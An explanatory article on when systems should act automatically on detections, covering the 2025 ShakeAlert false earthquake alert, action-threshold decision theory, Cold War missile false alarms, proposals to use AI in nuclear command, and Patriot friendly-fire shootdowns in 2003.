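# Acting automatically on algorithmic detections in high-consequence systems

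## How a detection becomes an action, and when acting is worth the risk

Many machines, such as smoke alarms, detect danger and respond to it. In high-consequence systems, the response carries its own risk. An air-defence battery may fire a missile, a car may brake hard, an implanted device may shock a heart, or a security program may cut a hospital's computer off from its network. In this field, a *detection* is a system's output indicating that something abnormal or dangerous is present, usually a score that has passed a threshold. An *automatic response* is an action the system takes on a detection without waiting for a person's approval.

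Because scores are sometimes wrong, a system may act on a danger that isn't there, possibly hurting people who were safe, or fail to act on a real danger, leaving people exposed to it. With a given set of sensors, designers can usually reduce one of these errors only by accepting more of the other. Decision theory has a short, easily derived formula for how far to go, but most of the difficulty is in determining the numbers that go into it.

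### The earthquake alert of 4 December 2025

On the morning of 4 December 2025, phones in Nevada and northern California sounded an alarm for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The alarm came from ShakeAlert, an early warning system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs with universities and other partners for California, Oregon and Washington. ShakeAlert detects the fast P-waves of an earthquake that has already begun, to warn people further away before the slower, more damaging S-waves arrive.

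The chain starts with about 1,400 seismic stations, according to *ShakeAlert Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025). *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (USGS, 2026) traces the false alert to five of them near the California-Nevada border. Three produced false readings because communications between Reno and the data processing centres had malfunctioned. A fourth had a defective seismometer. The fifth, in a town, picked up local noise, which is common at urban stations but seldom strong enough to matter.

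Software then turned these readings into a set of scores: a location, a magnitude, and an estimate, based on those two, of how hard the ground would shake at each place. The algorithm behind nearly all of ShakeAlert's initial detections needs P-wave arrivals from at least four stations, and the false event had five.

The federal Wireless Emergency Alert system, which reaches phones without any app, carries a ShakeAlert warning when the estimated magnitude is at least 5.0. It sends the warning to the area where the software predicts shaking of level 4 (light) or more on the Modified Mercalli scale. MyShake, a phone app from the University of California, Berkeley, uses lower thresholds of magnitude 4.5 and level 3. The estimated magnitude of 5.9 was high enough for both systems. The first message went out at 8:07:09 local time, with shaking expected in about 7 seconds in Carson City and about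 12 in Reno, according to the automatic record that ShakeAlert (2025) generated five minutes later.

The action was the alert itself, which urged people to "drop, cover and hold on" (KQED, *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by 'Something Out in the Field'*). It reached people in the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles away (Fang, 2025, *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*). ShakeAlert messages can also control machinery. *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists examples such as slowing trains, closing pipeline valves, and stopping lifts at the nearest floor with the doors open. USGS's account of the December alert describes only phone alerts.

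Within minutes, USGS cancelled the alert and announced on X that there had been no such earthquake, in a post that 2 News Nevada (2025) reprinted. The cancellation corrected what people believed, but by then anyone who meant to get under a table had already done so.

Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* that earthquake warnings differ from other public hazard warnings because neither scientists nor emergency managers have time to review an alert before it goes out. People need between 5 and 15 seconds to take cover, and delivery to a phone often takes several more. On 9 December 2024, a magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck about 39 miles east of Carson City. ShakeAlert (2024) recorded a first message 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began, which left about 2 seconds of warning for Carson City and about 6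 for Reno. If a duty seismologist had spent ten seconds checking the data first, neither city would have had any warning.

So the checking has to happen in software, in advance. ShakeAlert had such safeguards, but USGS concedes they were insufficient. Angie Lux, a project scientist at the Berkeley Seismology Lab, told Graff (*After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, 2025) that the system should have discarded the bad data but did not.

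The system has missed earthquakes more often than it has sent alerts too readily. Between October 2019 and September 2023 it sent 41 public alerts and missed 12 earthquakes, because the software put seven in the wrong place and underestimated the magnitude of five. In July 2019, before alerts covered all of California, two large earthquakes struck near Ridgecrest in the south of the state. In the magnitude 6.4 earthquake, none of the strongly shaken sites with usable recordings got a significant warning, and in the magnitude 7.1 earthquake, about 25 to 30% of such sites could have had a usable one. USGS and its partners spent years rebuilding the algorithms in response. One of the changes lets the early magnitude estimate grow faster in a big earthquake, but McGuire and colleagues report that it also produces systematic overestimates.

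### How much one detection is worth

A *false positive* is a detection when the thing looked for is absent. A *false negative*, or miss, is a failure to detect it when it is present. A detector's sensitivity is the share of real events that it detects, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless events that trigger it.

The number that matters when deciding whether to act is the *predictive value*, the share of detections that are true. Neither rate gives this number, because it also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all examined events that contain the thing being looked for.

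If a detector has 99% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, and 1 event in 10,000 is dangerous, a detection has only about a 1 in 100 chance of being true, despite the detector's 99% sensitivity. In a million events, 100 are dangerous, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless events, which adds 9,999 false detections. Of the 10,098 detections in total, 99 are true, so the predictive value is 0.98%.

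Even though this detector works properly, most of its detections are false, because harmless events are so much more common than real ones that even a small error rate produces more false detections than true ones. The calculation is easier in odds. Before the detection, the odds that a given event is real are 1 to 9,999. A detection is 99 times as likely for a real event as for a harmless one (99% against 1%), so it multiplies the odds by 99, to 1 to 101. The event is now much more likely to be real than it was before the detection, but it is still probably harmless.

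Predictive value also depends on what counts as "the thing looked for". MyShake counted more than 170 real alerts from 2019 to December 2025, and ShakeAlert's operations lead called the December alert the first with no earthquake behind it. If any real earthquake counts, then, the predictive value is above 99%. It is much lower for someone who only cares about damaging shaking, because most real earthquakes do no damage at most of the places that get an alert. Minson and colleagues use this stricter definition, and in some of their scenarios most alerts are false even though every alert corresponds to a real earthquake.

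A score can also come with a probability that the event is real. The score has good *calibration* when these probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the events it puts at 80% turn out to be real. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a score is useful. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) note in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a forecast that gives every case the same average probability is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide anything.

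### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, given all the evidence so far. Let *A* be the cost of wrongly acting and *M* the cost of wrongly holding back. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*A*. Holding back is a mistake with probability *p*, and its expected cost is *pM*. Acting is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*)*A* is less than *pM*, and rearranging gives the rule:

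act when *p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*, the probability above which acting has a lower expected cost than not acting. The formula is standard in the literature on decisions with unequal costs; *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives it in the same form. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The worse a miss is compared with a false alarm, the lower the threshold.

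Suppose a miss is twenty times as bad as a needless action, so that *A* = 1 and *M* = 20. The threshold for acting is then 1/21, or 4.8%. After one detection from the detector above, the probability that the detection is real is only 0.98%, well below the threshold. Acting has an expected loss of 0.99, against 0.20 for holding back. So even with 99% sensitivity, it is better to do nothing irreversible on a single detection. One detection would be enough only if a miss were more than 101 times as bad as a needless action.

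With other numbers the same rule favours acting on flimsy evidence. Minson and colleagues worked this out for earthquakes. They imagined a warning system that knows the final size and extent of every earthquake the moment it starts, then simulated ten million earthquakes and let the shaking vary around its predicted value as it does in real records. For a user who suffers damage when ground acceleration exceeds 20% of gravity, they varied the probability of damage at which the user takes action:

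| Act when the probability of damage reaches | Damaging earthquakes missed | Alerts that turn out false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 6% |
| 50% | 72% | 31% |
| 10% | 27% | 70% |

Even with perfect knowledge of the earthquake, then, a user who waits to act until damage is more likely than not will miss most damaging earthquakes. The base rate is again the reason, because small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones and a tiny fraction of them shake a given place much harder than expected. These unexpectedly damaging earthquakes outnumber the few large ones that the system could foresee as dangerous.

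Whether it pays to put up with the false alerts depends on the costs. Minson and colleagues use a single ratio, the cost of the preventable damage divided by the cost of the protective action. Crouching under a desk costs almost nothing, so the ratio is high. At a ratio of 100, acting at 50% probability saves the user 28% of the preventable losses. Acting at 5% saves 80%, although 79% of the alerts are then false. (In their set-up the user pays for the action even when the alert is true, so *M* is the damage minus the cost of acting, and the threshold works out as one divided by the ratio. By the formula this user should go lower still, to 1%.)

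A nuclear reactor is at the other end of the scale. Minson and colleagues cite a cost of more than $250 million for an emergency shutdown, not counting wear on the reactor, and they doubt that earthquake warnings are a good tool for nuclear plants. The same warning can be worth acting on for a person beside a bookcase but not for a nearby power station.

### Second opinions that are not independent

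After one detection, the probability of a real event in the example was 0.98%. If a second, independent detector of the same quality also goes off, the odds rise by another factor of 99, from 1:101 to 99:101, and the probability becomes 49.5%, ten times the action threshold. Requiring both detections means missing slightly more real events, because the chance that both detectors catch one is 98%, compared with 99% for a single detector.

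The second detection adds evidence only to the extent that the two detectors err independently. If whatever fooled one detector was bound to fool the other, the second detection would have come whether or not the first was correct, and the probability stays at about 1%. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*, in which one fault misleads several supposedly independent sensors or checks at once.

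Partial dependence between detectors weakens the evidence from a second detection more than one might expect. If a tenth of the false positives come from a fault that both detectors share, and the rest are independent, two detections give a probability of about 8%, instead of the 50% they would give if all were independent. If half of the false positives have a shared cause, the probability is 1.9%, which is back below the threshold.

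ShakeAlert requires detections from at least four stations so that no single defective instrument can start an alert. Five stations contributed to the December alert, but three had the same communications fault, and the other two would not have met the minimum. ShakeAlert also uses satellite-positioning stations, which measure how far the ground has moved and send their data by a largely independent route. By design, the algorithm that uses these data contributes only once the seismic magnitude estimate has reached 6.0 and its own estimate has reached 7.0. The seismic estimate in December was 5.9, so the satellite data played no part in the alert.

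A week later, five members of Congress rightly asked USGS why several stations would report shaking when none had occurred, and what safeguards validate anomalous readings before the public gets an alert (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). Answering this requires knowing what the agreeing stations have in common, not just how many agree.

### What the rule takes for granted

The formula compares *p* with a threshold, so *p* has to be the actual probability that the event is real. A change in the base rate commonly makes it wrong. Flores and colleagues observe that developers of medical models often deliberately train them on a more even mix of sick and healthy cases than a clinic will see. If the detector above is trained on half real events and half harmless ones, 99 in 100 detections in that mix are right, and a score of 0.99 is correct. If the same detector is then used where 1 event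 in 10,000 is real, the correct figure is 0.0098, but the output still reads 0.99. Rescaling the odds for the new base rate fixes this, provided someone knows that rate and real and harmless events each look the same as they did in training.

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact expected loss from a miscalibrated score. An error that doesn't move the score across the threshold causes no loss, because the decision stays the same. If the error does move it across, the expected loss per event is (*A* + *M*) times the distance between the true frequency and the threshold. Suppose a system assigns a 10% probability to a group of events when only 2% of them are real. With a threshold of 4.8%, it acts on all of them, and the expected loss per event is about 0.58 times the loss from a false action. A score therefore needs to be accurate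 near the threshold but can be badly off elsewhere.

A well-calibrated model can still lead to wrong decisions, because calibration is a property of averages. Suppose a group of events all score 4%, which is correct on average, but half have no chance of being real and half have an 8% chance. If the threshold for acting is between 4% and 8%, the system will act on none of them, even though it should act on the half with an 8% chance. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that neither recalibrating nor moving the threshold can fix this, and that the system needs a model that can distinguish the two halves.

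For rare dangers, a more basic obstacle is that hardly any examples exist to calibrate against. *A Novel Warning Identification Framework for Risk-Informed Anomaly Detection* (Spahic, Hepsø and Lundteigen, 2023) describes how, in industrial monitoring, this lack of data leads anomaly detectors to produce many false alarms, and how operators who learn to ignore them miss the early signs of real trouble.

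The rule also needs *A* and *M*, and people disagree about them. In June 2026, a real magnitude 5.6 earthquake in northern California set off alerts as far away as Reno, more than 180 miles from the epicentre, because the first estimate of its size was too high. Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said in *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (Palma, 2026) that she would rather get an alert and feel nothing than have the system leave too little margin and miss an earthquake that mattered to her. She was treating *M* as large relative to *A*, which is reasonable for someone who loses only a few seconds under a desk by acting. A surgeon in the middle of an operation might disagree. In many systems, the person who sets the threshold does not bear the consequences of either acting or missing an event.

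Finally, the derivation treats each decision in isolation. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Assured Autonomy* that in real operations, an action taken now changes which actions are possible later and how risky they are. For example, false alerts may make people less willing to respond to true ones. McGuire and colleagues expect some such effect from over-alerting but say that it is not yet well understood for earthquakes, and Minson and colleagues suggest that needless alerts might even serve as drills, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain for this system. A clearer example came after December, when operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations from ShakeAlert to prevent another false alarm. ShakeAlert uses Nevada data because earthquakes there can shake California, so this response to a false alarm made a miss more likely while those stations were off.

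When the coupling is strong enough, it produces a *cascade*, in which one automatic response creates the conditions that trigger the next. For example, two pumps might run in parallel, each with a detector that shuts it down at high pressure. If a false reading stops one, all the flow moves to the other, the pressure there really does rise, and its detector correctly stops it too. Each shutdown after the first follows from an accurate reading, so a rule applied to each one separately will allow them all.

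### Between acting and waiting

So far the system has had two choices. Most real designs have more, and they often do more good than a better threshold would.

A *partial action* is a smaller step that prevents much of the harm. With *A* = 1 and *M* = 20 as before, a reversible first step that causes a loss of only 0.1 if it proves needless has a threshold of 0.1/20.1, about 0.5%. One detection, at 0.98%, is enough to justify this step, though it falls far short of justifying the full response. This assumes that the step averts the whole loss. If it averts only half, *M* falls to 10, the threshold rises to 0.99%, and the single detection falls just below it. The step may also be hard to reverse, since an alert stops being reversible in practice once people have acted on it.

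Google grades its earthquake alerts for Android phones by expected shaking. The phone shows a silent notification for weak shaking and interrupts the user with a loud one for moderate or stronger shaking.

*Delay* means waiting for more data before acting, and even a few seconds can help. On 24 August 2026, a private warning network in China's Sichuan province, run by the Institute of Care-life, alerted its users to a magnitude 7.7 earthquake that was actually magnitude 4.7. By the institute's account, in Global Times' *False alarm* (2026), its estimate was 7.7 five seconds after the shock, 6.4 at six seconds and 3.7 at seven. Waiting two more seconds would have spared its users the panic. But if the earthquake had really been a 7.7, the people closest to it would have had two seconds less warning. Some other systems can wait longer, and a trial of implanted heart defibrillators found that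 a longer wait before acting can save lives.

ShakeAlert combines delay with partial action in a procedure called the Alert Pause. For the first five seconds after an initial alert, the warning can extend no further than 100 km from the epicentre. People nearby get the early, unreliable estimate at once because they have no time to spare, while people further away get a later, better one. In May 2023, ShakeAlert first estimated an earthquake near Prattville, California, at magnitude 6.4, then lowered the estimate to 5.5 within five seconds. McGuire and colleagues credit the pause with preventing needless emergency alerts in Sacramento. But a pause only helps if better information arrives while it lasts, which did not happen in December 2025, when the recorded estimate stayed at 5.9 throughout.

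*Confirmation* means requiring further evidence, such as another sensor or another kind of measurement. Requiring at least six stations would have blocked the December alert. It would also delay every true alert, because the waves take time to reach each additional station. The harm would be greatest at the edges of the network, where stations are sparse and ShakeAlert already misses earthquakes.

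A person can confirm a detection. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. If the person is slow or absent, the first system does nothing and the second acts anyway. A supervisor on the loop who needs a minute to understand a situation has no real control over an action that takes a second. ShakeAlert has neither arrangement when it issues an alert; people can only cancel the alert afterwards.

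*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) adds manual review as a third option with a fixed loss, *R*, which replaces the single threshold for acting with two. The system should hold back if the probability that the detection is correct is below *R*/*M*, act without review if it is above 1 − *R*/*A*, and refer the case to a person if it is in between. With *A* = 1, *M* = 20 and *R* = 0.1, the range for review runs from 0.5% to 90%, which includes both the single detection at 0.98% and the double one at 49.5%. Review stops being worthwhile only when *R* reaches about 0.95, nearly the loss from a false action.

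That calculation makes a strong case for human review, but it assumes the reviewer never errs. Real reviewers do, partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The calculation also ignores the time review takes. If the harm arrives before the reviewer finishes, as nearly always happens with earthquakes, the loss is the same as for a miss, plus the reviewer's wages.

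A *rate limit* caps how many actions a system may take in a given period, regardless of its scores. Suppose a company's security software may isolate at most ten computers an hour without approval. If a bad update makes it flag all 5,000 machines at once, only ten go offline in the first hour, and someone has time to notice. Because the cap doesn't depend on what went wrong, it still works when the scores are worthless, as in a common-cause failure, and it also slows a cascade. But if a real attack spread to hundreds of machines within minutes, the cap would leave nearly all of them connected.

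## Missile warning: false alarms of nuclear attack

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built networks of satellites, radars and computers to detect nuclear missiles in flight. Acting on a false detection could start a nuclear war, but a country that missed a real attack could lose its bombers, land-based missiles and leaders before it responded. Both networks raised false alarms. The American ones of 1979 and 1980 are the best documented, because two senators investigated them and the government later declassified many of its papers.

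### How American missile warning worked around 1980

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that a warning came in two steps. Infrared satellites would detect the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch, and ground radars would detect the missile itself minutes later. Because heat and radar echoes are different physical signs, whatever caused a false detection by a satellite was unlikely to cause one by a radar as well.

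The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, processed the data on its computers. It sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre, and a backup centre in Maryland. SAC's bombers and missiles would carry out much of any retaliation. The satellites, and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, also sent their data directly to all four posts. The other radars reported only to NORAD, so officers at SAC could check only part of what NORAD told them against the sensor data.

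Officers then assessed the warning in a series of conferences. Duty officers at the four posts held a "missile display conference" to look at the data. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order steps to protect the forces. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president, but by October 1980 nobody had called one.

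At the lowest level, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences from January 1979 to June 1980, most of them about natural heat sources and other harmless events. They held another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four cases went on to a threat assessment conference, of which one involved a falling rocket body, one a real Soviet training launch with an odd trajectory, and two computer failures. Hart and Goldwater describe detecting every launch without overloading the system with irrelevant detections as a continuing problem.

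### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Staff had been testing software on NORAD's computers, and simulated attack data had somehow passed into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

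Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though without the president on board. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, had told him about getting a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles, and then a second one reporting 2,200. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he got a third call, reporting that other warning systems showed no launches. NORAD officers told Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. If both accounts are right, the White House received the alarm before it learned of NORAD's doubts.

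Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but there was no money for it until afterwards. The General Accounting Office (GAO), in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), puts the cost of the new off-site test facility at $16 million.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the next alarms, in 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the missile counts would go, and the chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

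At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and the count soon jumped to 200. SAC phoned NORAD, whose officers saw no missiles. But within two minutes of the first display, SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in the US Department of Defense memorandum *False Missile Alert* (1980) that SAC did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous, since it might lose the bombers if it waited.

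The Pentagon's duty officer eventually called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But following the checklist for such a conference, the Pacific Command prepared its airborne command post for take-off. The plane took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, and stayed up for several hours.

NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the false missiles came back, and SAC's crews started their engines again. A software patch meant to catch the error had failed to do so. Brown's memorandum and a NORAD talking paper by Budura (1980), *3/6 June False Indications*, together give the missile counts at each post, including those from a six-second episode on 28 May that led to no alert:

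| Date (1980) | SAC | Pentagon | Backup centre | NORAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 | none | 9,000 | none |
| 3 June | 2, then 200, later 2,020 | 200, then 220 | none | none |
| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 | none |

Officers at all the posts disbelieved the June data within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and they differed from post to post. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all landed already.

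This was partly luck, because a chip that inserts 2s at random produces obvious nonsense. The data of November 1979 came from software written to imitate an attack, and it appeared on several posts' screens at once. Those screens all got their picture from NORAD, so their agreement added no evidence. Checking the data against the sensors exposed that false alarm.

After June, NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer looked like an attack report, and added a screen showing what it was sending to the other posts, which it previously had no way of seeing. Budura's paper also records a new rule that SAC would not put its forces on alert until NORAD had expressed confidence in the warning or the sensors' direct data supported it. Waiting for that confirmation leaves the bombers less time to escape.

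Brown told Carter to expect more false alerts, but said that the people reading the data left "no chance" of an irretrievable action. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, thinks this is too optimistic, because officers might have been readier to believe the screens if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same moment or relations with Moscow had been in crisis. Hart and Goldwater say that the United States was never close to nuclear war during the June alarms. But the command posts seemed confused after rejecting the false data, and the senators ask whether the officers could have recognised a real attack if it had followed a burst of stray signals. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

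### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites indicated one missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre outside Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. The usual explanation is that the satellites registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

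The Soviet side has published nothing like the American memoranda. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, confirmed in the 1990s that the alarm had happened and that Petrov had reported it as false. The account of Petrov's reasoning comes from Petrov himself, in interviews he gave years later, including to the journalist David Hoffman. He said that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he didn't trust the new system, and that ground radars showed nothing. He also said the decision was partly a gut feeling.

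Two of those reasons match the ones American officers gave in 1980. The argument based on the small number of missiles is weaker, because it depends on a guess about how an enemy would attack. It would have been wrong if the enemy had opened with a small strike aimed at command centres.

It is much less certain that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. His job was to pass on a warning, and he had no authority to launch weapons. Russia's mission to the UN said in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could have decided to use nuclear weapons on data from a single source. But Russia is an interested party, and its statement only describes procedure. Nobody knows what the Soviet leadership would have done that autumn if it had been told the warning was genuine.

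### The threshold for an action that cannot be undone

In the action threshold for a nuclear launch, *A*/(*A* + *M*), *A* is the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake, and *M* is the harm from wrongly holding back. Counting everyone the incoming attack would kill would overstate *M*, because launching in reply doesn't stop warheads already on their way. *M* covers only what a country loses by replying later with whatever weapons survive, and many survive if it has submarines at sea. Supporters of a fast launch would put *M* higher, because an enemy that expects to destroy most of the other side's weapons on the ground may be more tempted to attack.

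Suppose *A* is ten times *M*, so the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Suppose also that 1 in 100,000 warnings is a real attack. (This figure is invented because no such attack has occurred.) If three independent detectors, each with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, all report an attack, the probability that it is real rises to 90.7%, just short of the threshold. But if a shared fault, such as test data in the central computer, sets off all three detectors in one of every thousand false cases, the probability after three detections is only about 1%.

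A low base rate of attack is a strong protection against false alarms, but the rate doesn't stay low in a crisis. If the prior chance of a real attack rises to 1 in 100, the same three detections put the probability of attack at about 91%, even allowing for the shared fault. The chip is no less likely to fail during a crisis than in a quiet week, and its false alarm will look far more convincing, which is the danger that worried Sagan.

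Starting a bomber's engines uses some fuel and disrupts a night's sleep, but it might save the aircraft in a real attack. If failing to start them in a real attack would do a million times as much harm as starting them needlessly, they should be started whenever the probability of an attack is above about one in a million. In that case, SAC was right to act on a dubious display.

The other side might also react to the alert that a false alarm sets off. Five days after the November alarm, Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger." In 1980 reporters asked whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with their own, which the Americans would then detect. A defence official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviets had equally good safeguards. In such a cascade, each side would correctly detect a real alert by the other, even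 though a broken chip had caused the first one.

### Launching before the warheads land

*Launch on warning* means firing missiles after detecting an attack but before the incoming warheads land. American planners called their version "launch under attack". Supporters argue that an enemy could otherwise destroy the missiles in their silos, and that being able to fire them in time may deter an attack.

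Checking a warning takes time, and a missile attack would leave little of it. An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine could take less. In that time, the attack had to be detected and assessed, the president had to decide how to respond, and orders had to be sent. According to Gates, Brzezinski estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide. On 3 June 1980, the threat assessment conference closed 32 minutes after the first false display, by which time real missiles would have landed. Officers had stopped believing the display long before then, but they had not found out what was wrong with it.

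A country that waits for the first nuclear explosions before retaliating has evidence of an attack that a faulty computer chip could not have produced. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, argued that once launch under attack entered American war plans in the late 1970s, it weakened the requirement to confirm an attack before retaliating. Some critics would take the Minuteman missiles off high alert so that a false warning could not lead to a launch within minutes. Doing so would give up the ability to fire them before an incoming strike lands, which supporters of launch under attack consider its purpose.

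In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partly automatic alternative called Perimeter. If it lost contact with the country's leaders and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that transmitted firing orders to the missiles in their silos. Perimeter could in principle make a hasty launch less tempting, because leaders who trusted it would not have to act on a doubtful warning to ensure retaliation. But Blair was uneasy that so few people controlled the final step and that so much of the process was automatic.

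### Artificial intelligence in warning and command

In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American counterpart in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to respond. Their system would use artificial intelligence to detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces according to responses chosen in advance.

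Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, replied the next month that he favoured using AI across the Defense Department except in nuclear command and control. Luke O'Brien answered in the same magazine that the United States should not pursue a dead hand.

Choosing the response in advance saves the time a president would spend deciding, but it doesn't make the warning more accurate. In November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a convincing but false attack, and a system that acted on them would have responded to it. Perimeter, as historians describe it, had a stricter condition because it required nuclear explosions before it would act.

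There is a stronger case for more modest uses of AI. In *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, Karim (2026) reports that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, accepts that AI could process data faster and identify threats more accurately. Fausto also warns that its speed could shorten the time for deliberation, and that its output depends heavily on data quality.

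Warning systems have decades of records of sunlight, fires, rocket tests and falling debris, so a model could plausibly learn to dismiss many of the detections that once led to thousands of conferences. But there are no records of a nuclear attack, so developers would have to train the model on simulated ones. Such a model might well classify the simulated attack of 1979 as real, because it would have learned to recognize attacks from similar data.

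Software that assesses a warning two minutes sooner could help by giving the president two more minutes to think, or hurt if military planners shorten the schedule by two minutes instead. In 1980, the officers could see that SAC's screen disagreed with the sensors. If a program merges all the sensor data into a single probability, its users may no longer see such a disagreement. They may also have little reason to doubt a system that has been right about thousands of harmless events.

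### Resolution 80/23 and national promises of human control

The UN General Assembly addressed these risks on 1 December 2025 in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which covers the systems states use to command and control nuclear weapons. It lists shorter decision times, automation bias and misleading output among the dangers. In this non-binding resolution, the Assembly demanded that states keep human control and oversight over these systems, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines that rule out software starting a decision to use the weapons.

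The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the text or abstained, so China, which was not among the nine, must have abstained.

American diplomats said they opposed a separate, broader resolution on military AI because it could lead to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology", as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The same objection may explain the American vote on 80/23, but their statement was about the broader resolution.

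The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects the positions of the United States, Russia and China. None of them says it wants machines in charge. At treaty talks in May 2026, the United States repeated that it would "in all cases" keep a human in the loop for informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Russia said at the same talks that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by its top leaders. It has also opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. China and the United States jointly affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a Chinese white paper a year later called for human control of all relevant weapons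 systems.

Non-nuclear states have continued to press for human control. At a December 2026 conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on those states to guarantee it, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

The promises differ most on whether humans must be involved in assessing a warning. Britain, France and the United States pledged in 2022 to keep humans involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons, which should include assessing a detection. The joint US-Chinese statement of 2024 covers only the decision. Under that wording, a president would still count as being in control if they had three minutes to approve a recommendation produced entirely by software.

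## Patriot air defence: friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its crews have far less time to question a detection than the officers who judged the nuclear warnings of 1979 and 1980, and their weapons are ready to fire. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably destroyed all of them. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

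### How Patriot classifies a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van from which two soldiers control engagements. The computer follows each object on radar as a *track* and compares its flight with stored profiles of known weapons. It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded radio query and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. An object that flies like a missile and doesn't reply appears on the screen as a missile.

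For a ballistic missile, the system also predicts where it will land. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, said that Patriot units did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where they were predicted to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Holding fire on a missile heading for empty desert does almost no harm, however certain the detection.

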